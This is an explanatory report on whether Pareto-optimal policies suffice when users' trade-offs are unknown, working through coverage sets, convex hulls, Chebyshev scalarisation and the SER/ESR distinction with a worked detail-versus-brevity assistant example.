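# Are Pareto-optimal policies enough when users' trade-offs are unknown?

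## Several objectives, unknown weights, and three meanings of "enough"

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices judged on more than one quality. The operator of a reservoir wants electricity from the dam, water for farmers and a low risk of floods. A doctor wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) opens with both examples. The qualities conflict, so usually no option is best on all of them, and somebody has to trade one against another. The usual first filter is Pareto optimality, which removes an option if another is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one.

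Builders of language models now face the same problem with a very large and mixed public. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) start from the observation that helpfulness, harmlessness and humour trade off against one another and that different users want different trade-offs. Work of this kind often aims for Pareto-optimal behaviour. Whether that is enough when the builder doesn't know a given user's preferred trade-off depends on which of at least three meanings of "enough" is intended.

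### Policies, scores and weights

An objective is a quality on which a system is scored, where higher is better. A policy is a rule that determines how the system acts or answers in each situation. A deterministic policy always gives the same response in a given situation, while a stochastic policy picks among several at random. A policy's value vector lists its average score on each objective over many runs. In Hayes and colleagues' formal definition, the system acts over many steps, and the value vector is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. For an assistant that is scored only once an answer is complete, this is the average score per answer on each objective.

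This report's running example is an assistant with two objectives, detail and brevity. The numbers are invented, but the two qualities are real. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements of model answers, has annotators rate each answer on a scale from succinct to verbose, relative to the length the prompt calls for. Under its guidelines, an answer counts as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from rich detail. An answer can therefore be long but contain little, which is a good reason to score detail and brevity separately.

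The assistant has four deterministic policies and must commit to one for each user. Policy A writes exhaustive answers and scores 10 on detail and 0 on brevity, written (10, 0). Policy B writes one-liners and scores (0, 10). Policy C writes compact answers that keep the main reasons and scores (6, 6). Policy U writes long, lightly trimmed answers and scores (7.5, 3).

Deciding which policy is best for a user requires a utility function, which turns a value vector into a single number for that user. The simplest is a weighted sum. Each objective has a non-negative weight for how much it matters to the user, and the weights add up to one. A policy's utility is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With two objectives, one number describes the user, because a weight of w on detail leaves 1 − w for brevity. Policy A is then worth 10w, policy B is worth 10(1 − w), and policy C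 is worth 6 to every user because both its scores are 6. Policy U is worth 7.5w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 4.5w.

| Policy | Detail | Brevity | Utility at weight w | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | 2 | 5 | 8 | w above 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 8 | 5 | 2 | w below 0.4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | w from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| U | 7.5 | 3 | 3 + 4.5w | 3.9 | 5.25 | 6.6 | no value of w |

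A beats C when 10w > 6, or w > 0.6, and B beats C when 10(1 − w) > 6, or w < 0.4. At each border the two utilities are equal, so the user is indifferent. U comes closest to winning at w = 0.6, where its utility is 5.7 and A and C both have 6.

### Dominance and the front

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Without the second condition, two policies with identical scores would dominate each other. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no available policy dominates.

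All four policies are on the front. A has the highest detail score and B the highest brevity score, so no other policy matches either of them on both. A and U give more detail than C but are less brief, while B is briefer but gives less detail. Only A gives more detail than U, and A scores zero on brevity. By contrast, C would dominate a fifth policy that gave the same information as C and then repeated itself, scoring (6, 2), because C has equal detail and more brevity.

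Dominance gives only a partial ordering. It ranks C above its padded version but leaves A and B unranked, because each is better on one objective. Ranking those two requires information about the user that the scores don't contain.

Policy U is on the front, but it is not the best choice for any user whose preferences are a weighted sum. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that where the front bends inwards, it can contain trade-offs that no linear weighting favours. U lies in such a dent between A and C. It may still be the best choice for a user with an ordinary preference that no weighted sum describes. For example, a user might need a detail score of at least 7 and, once that is met, want the shortest answer. B and C fail the requirement, A meets it with a brevity of 0, and U meets it with a brevity of 3, so this user prefers U.

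U's place on the Pareto front also depends on the rule that the assistant must commit to one policy. If it could toss a fair coin between A and C for each request, its average scores would be (8, 3), which dominates U. So whether a policy is on the front depends on which policies are available, including whether random choice is allowed.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Pareto-optimal policies are enough" can mean any of the following:

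1. Users lose nothing when the builder discards dominated policies.
2. The front, offered as a menu, holds a best policy for every user.
3. Any single policy on the front is good enough to deploy for all users.

The claim about discarding is the most modest because it assumes only monotonicity, meaning that a user's utility never falls when a score rises. For such users, *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) gives the supporting guarantee that, for every allowed policy, the front contains one that scores at least as high on every objective. The padded policy is worth 6w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 4w, and C is worth 6. C is better at every weight below 1 and equal at w = 1, where the user does not care about brevity. The builder can therefore delete the padded policy without knowing w.

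Lee and colleagues note that a policy that maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but a zero weight guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy is strictly better on every objective. For example, a new policy that scores (1, 10) would dominate B because it is as brief and slightly more detailed. A user with w = 0 values both at 10, so a builder who trains for exactly that user may end up with B. That user loses nothing, but anyone with even a small interest in detail would be better off with the new policy.

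The menu claim is stronger because it concerns each user's best policy, not just the replacement of bad ones. In the example, it holds for every user with a weighted sum: B is best for weights below 0.4, C for those in the middle, and A for those above 0.6. These users don't need U, so A, B and C already form a coverage set, the literature's term for a set that contains a best policy for every user in a stated class. But a menu is useful only if each user gets the right policy from it. Hayes and colleagues therefore make policy selection a separate step in their design process, after training.

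The single-policy claim would permit that, but the claim is false. Suppose the builder deploys A, which is Pareto-optimal. A user with w = 0, who cares only about brevity, gets a utility of 0 from A but would have got 10 from B and 2 even from the padded policy. So a policy that the builder was right to discard can serve a particular user better than one the builder kept. Discarding the padded policy was still right because C replaces it and gives the same user 6. The guarantee holds for the front as a whole, and no longer holds once the builder offers only one policy from it.

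C may well be the natural compromise in this example, and it gives every user 6. But users at either extreme get 4 points less than they could have had, a shortfall called regret. Whether C is the right policy to deploy for everyone depends on how many users are at the extremes and how much their regret should count. Pareto optimality accounts for neither factor, and A, B, C and U are all Pareto-optimal.

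It is easy to move from the safe claims to the unsafe one, partly because the goal of training is often a single policy. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) states its goal as obtaining an optimal policy in the Pareto set. Its method maximises one primary objective and sets a floor for each of the others. In the assistant example, if detail is the primary objective, a floor of 0 on brevity selects A, 1 selects U, 5 selects C and 7 selects B. Every floor yields a Pareto-optimal policy, so optimality alone does not determine which floor to choose, and whoever sets it decides which users get what they want. The paper also calls for models that can move along the front to suit a preference, which again means offering a menu of policies.

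### Why the weights are unknown

None of this would matter much if each user's w were known in advance. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) separates the cases by when the weights become available. In the known-weights case, the builder has them before training and can aim for one policy, while in the unknown-weights case they become known after training but before the system acts. In the "decision support" case, the user chooses from the set of policies, so the weights stay implicit in the choice. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) similarly say in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that one policy suffices if the utility function is known in advance and fixed, but that a set is safer if the function is unknown, likely to change or hard to write down.

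Assistants for the general public fall on the second side of that line, first because users seldom state their weights. Agnihotri and colleagues make this point and add that weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would be hard to interpret anyway. Lee and colleagues' system takes weights as percentages at the start of the prompt, for instance "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", which works if someone can supply them. Ordinary prompts leave out much simpler things. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met unstated requirements by default 41.1% of the time, and that prompts with such gaps were twice as likely to do worse after a change of model or wording. A default that happens to suit a user today is therefore weak evidence that the builder knows what the user wants.

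People also disagree about the two qualities in the example. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, re-examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged the same pairs of answers. After setting aside ties and mild preferences, they found that annotators preferred opposite answers in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In hand-labelled samples, verbosity was a cause of 38% and 44% of these disagreements. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Some of the disagreement came from error, with faulty answers playing a part in 14% and 24% of the sampled cases. But most of it looks like a difference in taste, and a builder who trains on the majority vote discards that information.

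However, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found only a small advantage for personalisation when 530 people compared four models without knowing which was which. On the opening answer, participants picked the model with a component fitted to their own past ratings in 31.8% of trials and the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5%. They also tended to prefer longer opening answers, with each extra 100 characters associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite. People may be more alike than the disagreement figures suggest, or the fitting method may have extracted little from each person's data. The experiment does not settle which. The general preference for longer answers also indicates only roughly the average of w, while the problem with policy A comes from users whose w is far below that average.

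Finally, users' weights change, sometimes only temporarily. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter balances cost, comfort and reliability differently on the day of an important meeting. Other changes last longer. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure probably overstates how fast a preference for long answers changes, because participants had named the six preferences as ones the event might affect, and the topics were everyday ones such as food, risk and work style.

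Kirk and colleagues found much more stability over a longer period. Two years after describing how they wanted an AI system to behave, 92.0% of the participants agreed that the description still held, although 46.8% edited it when given the chance. Both findings can be true, because a sentence such as "be clear and don't waste my time" can stay accurate for years while its author's w drifts from 0.3 to 0.5, which in the example changes the best policy from B to C.

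However, users can change their minds about an answer without changing their weights. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that participants often revised their first ratings of a model's answers after acting on those answers, especially for accuracy and relevance. Those users may have wanted the same thing throughout and discovered that the answer had less of it than they thought. The builder needs to measure the policy better if the score was wrong, but choose a different policy from the menu if the weights changed.

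## When the Pareto front contains a best policy for every user

The menu claim, that the Pareto front contains a best policy for every user, can be proved from three premises. First, the user's utility rises whenever one score rises and no other falls. Second, the user judges a policy by its average scores over many uses, a criterion called scalarised expected returns (SER). Third, a best policy exists for that user, meaning an available policy that no other available policy beats.

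If a policy P is not on the front, another available policy, Q, has average scores at least as high as P's on every objective and higher on at least one. Each user's utility rises with each score, so they get more utility from Q than from P, and P is not best for any user. Every best policy is therefore on the front. This holds for any shape of utility function that meets the premises, so a builder can compute the front before knowing anything else about the user.

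For a user who is indifferent to an objective, like the one with w = 0, a policy Q that dominates P may be only as good as P, so a best policy can lie off the front. The front still contains a best policy, though perhaps not all of them, because each policy off the front is dominated by some policy on it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows this dominance result for reinforcement learning.

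The guarantee that the Pareto front contains a best policy for every user depends heavily on scalarised expected returns (SER), the assumption that users judge a policy by its average results. If a user instead judges each answer separately, a dominated policy can be best for them, as the next section explains.

### Does a best policy exist?

With four policies to choose from, one of them must be best for any given user. If the assistant may choose at random, it has infinitely many policies, and an infinite set does not always contain a best one.

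If policies are now judged on averages, the user who needs a detail score of at least 7 and then wants the shortest answers does best by using policy A for 25% of requests and policy C for the rest, which gives (7, 4.5). But if this user wants detail strictly above 7, no policy is best. Using A for 26% of requests gives (7.04, 4.44), but 25.1% is better, and 25.01% is better still. Any share above 25% can be improved by choosing a smaller one that is still above 25%.

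A utility that rises strictly with every score can also lack a best policy. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) proves this with two actions that score (1, 0) and (0, 1). The user's utility is the second score plus half the first, with a bonus of 1 if the first score is above zero. Choosing the first action with probability p gives 2 − p/2 for any p above zero, but only 1 when p is exactly zero. As p shrinks toward zero, the utility approaches 2 but never reaches it. The user loses very little, because all these policies are on the front and some come within any chosen margin of 2.

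If there are finitely many states and actions, the achievable value vectors form a closed and bounded set, and every continuous function has a maximum on such a set. Rodriguez-Soto uses this to prove that every continuous utility function has a best policy under SER from any given starting state.

The best policy can depend on the starting state, though. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the system first collects (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The utility of a total (x, y) is √(x² + 1) + y/20. From the start, the two totals are (3, 20), worth 4.16, and (4, 1), worth 4.17, so the best plan is to take (3, 1). After the first step, however, a user who counts only what is still to come values (2, 20) at 3.24 and (3, 1) at 3.21. Because the preference reverses, no policy, stochastic or not, is best at both points. The Pareto front contains a best policy for the choice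 made at the start, but the user may not still prefer that policy halfway through. Users whose utility is a weighted sum, or an increasing function of one, never face this reversal.

### A smaller menu for weighted sums

Users who rank policies by a weighted sum of the objectives don't need the whole Pareto front. In this literature, the convex hull is the set of policies that maximise a weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. (In geometry, the term covers every mixture of the points, including bad ones.) A convex coverage set is any subset of the hull that contains a best policy for each choice of weights.

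If the assistant must commit to one deterministic policy, its hull is A, B and C, the coverage set from the first section. If it can choose among them at random, the hull is infinite. At w = 0.6, A and C are both worth 6, so every mixture of A and C is also worth 6 and belongs to the hull. The same is true of mixtures of B and C at w = 0.4. But no mixture is worth more to a linear user than the best of A, B and C, so these three remain a convex coverage set.

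Mixing policies can't help a user with linear utility because the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts' utilities. For a user with w = 0.8, policy A is worth 8 and C is worth 6. A policy that uses A 40% of the time and C otherwise is worth 6.8, which is less than this user would get from always using A.

The same reasoning extends to systems that act over many steps. Once a user's weights are fixed, each step's list of rewards can be replaced by its weighted sum. Averaging and adding preserve weighted sums, so maximising this single reward also maximises the user's utility. This is now an ordinary single-objective problem. With finitely many states and actions, it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that the policy always takes the same action in a given state. Rodriguez-Soto uses this construction to prove that users with linear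 utilities never need any other kind of policy.

The coverage set can therefore be finite even though there are infinitely many possible weights. An assistant that distinguishes three kinds of request and can answer each in four styles has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 deterministic stationary policies. Each weight has a best policy among the 64, so a complete menu for linear users needs at most 64 entries.

### Policies that no weighted sum selects

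Policy U, which scores (7.5, 3), is on the deterministic front but missing from the smaller menu because no weight selects it. A mixture that uses A 40% of the time and C 60% scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 on detail and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 on brevity. It beats U on both, so it is worth more than U at any weight. The mixture's value is a weighted average of A's and C's, so at each weight at least one of them must also be worth more than U.

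On a graph with detail on one axis and brevity on the other, the straight line from A to C passes through (7.5, 3.75), and U lies below that line. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight ruler in from the top right, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches a policy. The ruler touches A or C before it reaches U.

Choosing between policies at random fills in the dent. If the assistant tosses a weighted coin once, before it starts, and then follows either A or C throughout, its average scores lie on the straight line between theirs, at a point set by the coin's weighting. Allowing such mixtures of any two policies makes the achievable set convex, which means it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For each point on the front of a convex set, some straight line touches the set there without cutting through it, so each point maximises some weighted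 sum of the scores.

Tossing one coin at the start to choose a policy is awkward in practice, and most reinforcement learning looks for stationary policies, which may randomise afresh at each step. It is less obvious that their value vectors form a convex set, because changing the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the system visits the others. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that they do. According to the paper, researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregularly shaped, and had distrusted weighted sums for that reason.

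One way to prove the result uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value vector is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the frequency of its state and action. A third policy can match the average of two policies' frequencies by choosing actions in each state in proportion to the averaged frequencies. Its value vector is then the midpoint of the other two.

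Qiu and colleagues sharpen this result for problems with a fixed number of steps. They show that the achievable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and that a policy is on the Pareto front exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the objectives with all weights positive. They also confirm that weighted sums can miss part of the front when policies must be deterministic.

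So if choosing between policies at random is acceptable, A, B and C are enough for many users with nonlinear utility functions too. Hayes and colleagues note that mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set can serve users with any increasing utility function. The user who needs a detail score of 7 gets a brevity score of 4.5 from a mixture of A and C, compared with 3 from U. It is then enough to store three policies and a rule for choosing between them, instead of an infinite front.

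A mixed policy suits only users who care about the average score. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a doctor who picked their medicine at random. Similarly, the mixed assistant scores (7, 4.5) only on average. A quarter of its answers are exhaustive and the rest are compact, so a user never sees an answer with that score.

### Why training can still miss part of the front

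Every point on the front maximises some weighted sum, but a training run won't necessarily find it. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a system moves at random between two states, the policy picks one of two actions in each, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies have values of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). The policy at (10, 2.5) is like U in that no deterministic policy dominates it, but a policy that varies its action in the first state can reach (10, 4.5).

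To get that better policy from a weighted sum, the builder must put a weight of exactly one half on the first objective. At 0.49 the best policy is the corner (6.5, 8), and at 0.51 it is the corner (12.5, 2). Even at one half, every policy on the edge between the two corners ties for best, so training may stop anywhere along it. Lu and colleagues add that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which rules out nearly all of the front.

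This doesn't affect linear users, since the corners already include a best policy for each of them. It matters for users with other utility functions if the builder wants one trained policy for each of them instead of a random choice between corners. To address this, Lu and colleagues add the same term to every objective's reward. The term is a strongly concave function of the policy's action probabilities, such as entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. It breaks the ties along an edge, so a small change in the weights moves the policy slightly instead of making it jump from one corner to another. The resulting policy is optimal for the altered rewards but only nearly optimal for the original ones. On simulated robot tasks, the algorithm matched or beat earlier methods, and its results varied much less between random seeds.

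### Chebyshev scalarisation

A builder who can't use random choice needs a different rule to reach U. Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point, which combines the best achievable score on each objective. Here that point is (10, 10), which no policy attains. The rule multiplies each policy's shortfall from the ideal on each objective by that objective's weight, then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With ideal scores zᵢ, policy scores Vᵢ and weights vᵢ, it minimises the maximum over i of vᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ). Qiu and colleagues' version adds a tiny constant to each ideal score.

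With a weight of 0.7 on detail and 0.3 on brevity, the two rules disagree:

| Policy | Shortfall in detail | Shortfall in brevity | Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) | Weighted sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| U | 2.5 | 7 | 2.1 | 6.15 |

The weighted sum selects A, whose perfect detail compensates for its missing brevity. Under the Chebyshev rule, nothing compensates for the worst shortfall, so U wins for every weight on detail between about 0.64 and 0.8. On the graph, the Chebyshev rule replaces the weighted sum's straight line with a right-angled corner, which fits into the dent. The same weights mean different things under the two rules, so a user who says "70% detail" has not said which rule to apply.

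Chebyshev scalarisation is useful with stochastic policies too. Every mixture of A and C ties under the weighted sum at w = 0.6, but Chebyshev scalarisation selects each one with different weights. A weight of about 0.65 on detail selects (7, 4.5), the mixture that suits the user with the threshold. Qiu and colleagues prefer the rule because the builder can reach any point on the front by changing the weights.

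But the rule can return a dominated policy when there is a tie. Suppose U is unavailable but the padded policy from the first section, which scores (6, 2), is still available. C and the padded policy both fall 4 short on detail, which gives each a largest weighted shortfall of 2.8 at a weight of 0.7. The rule therefore ranks them equally, although C is much briefer. This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that Chebyshev solutions are weakly Pareto-optimal when all weights are positive, and fully Pareto-optimal if the solution is also unique. They also prove that a smoothed version of the rule, which replaces the hard maximum, separates weakly from fully Pareto-optimal policies more cleanly.

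The hard maximum also makes training difficult. Qiu and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an algorithm can solve it in alternating steps. In one variant, the system explores its environment once and then computes a policy for any weights without exploring again. Their algorithms cover only stochastic policies, so the deterministic case, where weighted sums fail outright, remains open. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines Chebyshev weights with actor-critic training, in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them. The goal is Pareto stationarity, a local condition under which no small change to the policy improves every objective at once.

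### Recovering the front from comparisons

All of this assumes that the builder can score each objective. In practice, the scores often have to be inferred from people's comparisons of two pieces of behaviour, which may not contain enough information to recover the front.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) proves that a learner can recover the whole Pareto front from a perfect teacher's preferences if the front is convex. The learner shows the teacher two stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and the teacher says which stretch is better under those weights. The teacher must be able to answer for any pair and any weights without contradicting an earlier answer, and the answers must reflect a true, bounded reward. Nearby weights must also share the same optimal policy, so that a finite grid of weights is enough. The learner then recovers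 the front by keeping the best policy for each set of weights in the grid.

The stretches of behaviour must also be long enough that what happens afterwards can't reverse the comparison between them. If rewards are at most 1 in size, each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the two stretches differ by at least 0.5 in total, Mu and colleagues' formula requires at least 36 steps.

For fronts with dents, the teacher compares policies on one objective at a time. These answers are enough to find U because dominance is defined objective by objective. However, both procedures can keep dominated policies when there are ties. The one for dented fronts discards a policy only if another is strictly better on every objective, so it would keep the padded policy, which ties with C on detail. The grid has a similar problem where a weight is zero. As written, the procedures deliver only weak Pareto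 optimality, so a builder who wants the true front has to remove the remaining dominated policies.

In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was a program that computed its answers from the true rewards. Their method performed nearly as well as training directly on those rewards in benchmark tasks, and better in an energy-storage task and a highway-driving task. These results are good evidence for the learning algorithm, but little evidence that people can answer the questions the teacher was given. Few users could say reliably which of two answers they would prefer if they cared 70% about detail.

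*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) requires much less. An expert sees two pieces of behaviour, without any weights, and says whether the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" indicates that the objectives conflict, as they do between A and B. Most existing methods discard such answers.

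To learn from these answers, Drago and colleagues model how likely each one is. They calculate the difference between the two options on each objective. A large total difference in favour of one option makes a clear preference for it more likely, while a wide spread among the differences makes "incomparable" more likely. Comparing A with B gives differences of +10 and −10, so the total is zero and the spread is large. A parameter called conflict sensitivity sets how strongly the spread affects these probabilities.

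With unlimited answers, the learner can recover the sum of the objectives exactly, but it can recover the conflict between them only up to an unknown scale, because a stronger conflict and a higher sensitivity produce the same answers. With two objectives, the learner also can't tell which is which, and with three or more, it can reconstruct them in infinitely many ways.

Suppose the learner has fitted the answers perfectly and then trains policies on weighted sums of the recovered objectives. Whether these policies are Pareto-optimal for the expert's true objectives depends on the number of objectives and on how far the weights are from equal:

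- With equal weights, the policy is always optimal for the true sum of the objectives.
- With two objectives, every choice of positive weights gives a Pareto-optimal policy.
- With three objectives, the guarantee holds for weights within a distance of about 0.41 from equal. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% qualify, but 70%, 20% and 10% do not. Further out, the policy is only approximately Pareto-optimal. In the worst case, another policy could beat it on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective.
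- With more than three, the safe region around equal weights shrinks, and there is no guarantee outside it.

These results are weaker on real data. The expert's utilities must be linear in features the learner already knows, and training can get stuck in a local optimum, which adds an error that more comparisons don't remove. Drago and colleagues avoid that error for two objectives but leave open whether it can be avoided for three.

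More important for the menu claim, the recovered policies are on the front but needn't cover it. The learner has to fix a value for the conflict sensitivity, and the theory requires that value to be at least as high as the true one. Overestimating it pulls all the weights towards equality. In the assistant example, if the value is twice the true one, trying every weight from 0 to 1 covers only effective weights from 0.25 to 0.75, which still yields A, B and C. At ten times the true value, the range is 0.45 to 0.55, and the menu contains only C. Because C is Pareto-optimal, a check for dominated policies wouldn't reveal that A and B, which some users wanted, are missing.

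## When a Pareto-dominated policy is best for a user

The proof in the previous section relied on scalarised expected returns (SER), which applies a user's utility function u to the average scores. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) instead applies u to each outcome and then averages the utilities. If Z stands for the scores from a single use, SER is u(E[Z]) and ESR is E[u(Z)]. Under ESR, a policy that the Pareto front leaves out can be best for a user.

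*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient choosing between two treatments, each scored on efficacy and comfort. One is a gamble that either works perfectly but provides no comfort, or is perfectly comfortable but doesn't work. The other reliably provides moderate efficacy and comfort. The patient wants a balance, so the utility function is the product of the two scores.

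| Treatment | Outcomes | Average scores | Utility under SER | Utility under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally likely | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Steady | always (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

The gamble Pareto-dominates the steady treatment on average outcomes, but a patient who is treated only once gets just one of the gamble's two outcomes. Both are worth nothing to this patient, so the steady treatment is better.

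The example doesn't depend on the product's awkward behavior at zero, where a patient with no comfort gains nothing from more efficacy. If we add 0.01 to each score before multiplying, utility rises strictly with both scores, and the steady treatment still has higher utility (0.2116 versus 0.0101).

### Averages or single outcomes

For users who score outcomes with a weighted sum, the two criteria agree because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. Policies A, B and C therefore still include a best policy for every such user of the assistant, whichever criterion they use. The criteria can disagree only for users whose trade-offs are nonlinear.

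An example in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the choice between SER and ESR should depend on the period over which good and bad results can offset each other. If the law limits a power plant's emissions over a whole year, good days can offset bad ones, and SER is the right criterion. If the city fines the plant for every day above a limit, ESR is the right one. Papers in this field usually recommend SER for a policy that runs many times and ESR for one that runs once, but the plant runs every day in both cases, so the number of runs doesn't determine the criterion.

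An assistant also runs many times, and some of its users can't offset a bad answer with a good one. Consider the user who needs a detail score of at least 7 and then wants brevity, and suppose every answer must meet that requirement. An answer below 7 on detail is worth 0 to this user, and any other answer is worth 1 plus its brevity score. If each policy scores the same every time, policy A is worth 1, U is worth 4, and B and C are worth 0.

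Under SER, this user's best choice was to use A for 25% of requests and C for the rest, which averages (7, 4.5). But three out of four of those answers fail the requirement, so under ESR the mixture is worth only 0.25. The best choice is then U, even though using A 40% of the time and C 60% beats it on both averages. Under ESR, a mixture is always worth the weighted average of its parts, so no user gains from choosing randomly between policies. A menu of A, B and C with a rule for mixing them gives this user a utility of 1, instead of the 4 they would get from U.

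Dominated options can also appeal to people who like risk. In another of Hayes and colleagues' examples, one lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance, while the other gives (1, 3) with a 90% chance and (10, 2) with a 10% chance. The first has the higher average on both objectives, (3, 3) against (1.9, 2.9). But a player whose utility is the sum of the squared scores prefers the second under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because squaring gives the rare 10 a lot of weight.

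The loss from offering only the Pareto front can be large. In one randomly generated problem, Röpke and colleagues found that for a user whose utility is the product of the two scores, the best policy on the front gave a utility of 34.87, while a dominated policy gave 49.59. For a user whose utility is the lower of the two scores, the figures were 5.37 and 6.49. This single illustrative problem doesn't show how often users lose this much.

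### Comparing whole distributions

A builder making a menu for ESR users has to compare each policy's full distribution of outcomes. Hayes and colleagues compare policies using the cumulative distribution function F(v), the probability that an outcome is at or below v on every objective. One policy ESR-dominates another if its F is never higher than the other's and is lower for at least one v. The ESR set consists of the policies that no available policy ESR-dominates.

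They illustrate this with five imaginary vaccines, rated from 0 to 5 on safety and effectiveness. The third vaccine averages 3.8 on safety and 3.5 on effectiveness, which beats all the others, so it is alone on the Pareto front. The first vaccine averages only 3.7 and 1.85. But the third has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1, while the first's safety rating never falls below 2. The ESR set contains both, and a patient who fears severe side effects might well choose the first. However, learning whole distributions takes a lot of data. Their algorithm needed about 120,000 trials to find this set reliably, even though no vaccine had more than four possible outcomes.

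Röpke and colleagues use a slightly stricter relation called distributional dominance. It keeps the same condition on F but also requires the better policy to have a strictly better distribution on at least one individual objective. The policies that no other policy distributionally dominates form the distributional undominated set (DUS). A policy that distributionally dominates another also has better averages, so the DUS contains the whole Pareto front and therefore serves SER users as well.

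The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) is smaller, because it also excludes any policy that a mixture of others distributionally dominates. Excluding these policies makes sense under ESR, because if a user prefers the mixture, at least one policy in it must be worth at least as much to them as the mixture. U stays in the CDUS, because it always scores 7.5 on detail and 3 on brevity, and every mixture of A, B and C sometimes scores lower on one of these. The padded policy from the first section is excluded, because C always matches it on detail and beats it on brevity.

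The CDUS can leave out policies that SER users want. Suppose the builder must commit to one of three policies. The first always gives (1, 5), the second always gives (5, 1), and the third gives (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal chance. The third averages (2, 2) and is on the Pareto front. But a coin toss between the first two distributionally dominates it, so it is not in the CDUS.

Röpke and colleagues measured the sets on random problems with two objectives, five problems of each size:

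| Problem | Average number of policies in the DUS | Share of the DUS in the CDUS | Share on the Pareto front | Share in the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

In these experiments, the CDUS always contained the whole front. The counts are approximate because the algorithm merged similar distributions whenever an intermediate set grew past a limit of 10 to 20. Even with this merging, the largest problems took 17 hours on average and produced a CDUS of more than 300 policies. That is far too many for a user to read through, and these problems are tiny compared with those a language model would pose.

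### Which users the guarantee covers

The theorem behind these sets applies to fewer users than the examples suggest. Röpke and colleagues prove that a policy that distributionally dominates another has higher expected utility if there are two objectives, utility rises strictly with both scores, and the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ is never positive. The cross-derivative measures how the value of an extra point on one objective changes as the score on the other rises, so the last condition means that extra brevity is worth no more in a detailed answer than in a thin one.

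Weighted sums and the lottery player's sum of squares meet this condition because their cross-derivatives are zero. The product of two scores has a cross-derivative of +1, meaning that comfort is worth more the better the treatment works. The theorem therefore does not cover the patient in the motivating example. The assistant user with the strict requirement is similar, because they value brevity only once an answer has enough detail.

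The steady treatment and U both survive distributional dominance anyway, but other good options don't. Two options in Röpke and colleagues' appendix make it possible to check:

- Option X gives (2, 4) with probability 2/3 and (4, 2) with probability 1/3.
- Option Y gives (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4), each with probability 1/3.

X ESR-dominates Y, because F is never higher for X and is lower at (2, 2), an outcome that only Y can produce. The ESR set for these two options therefore contains only X. But a user with the product utility gets more from Y (9.33) than from X (8), because Y sometimes scores high on both objectives at once.

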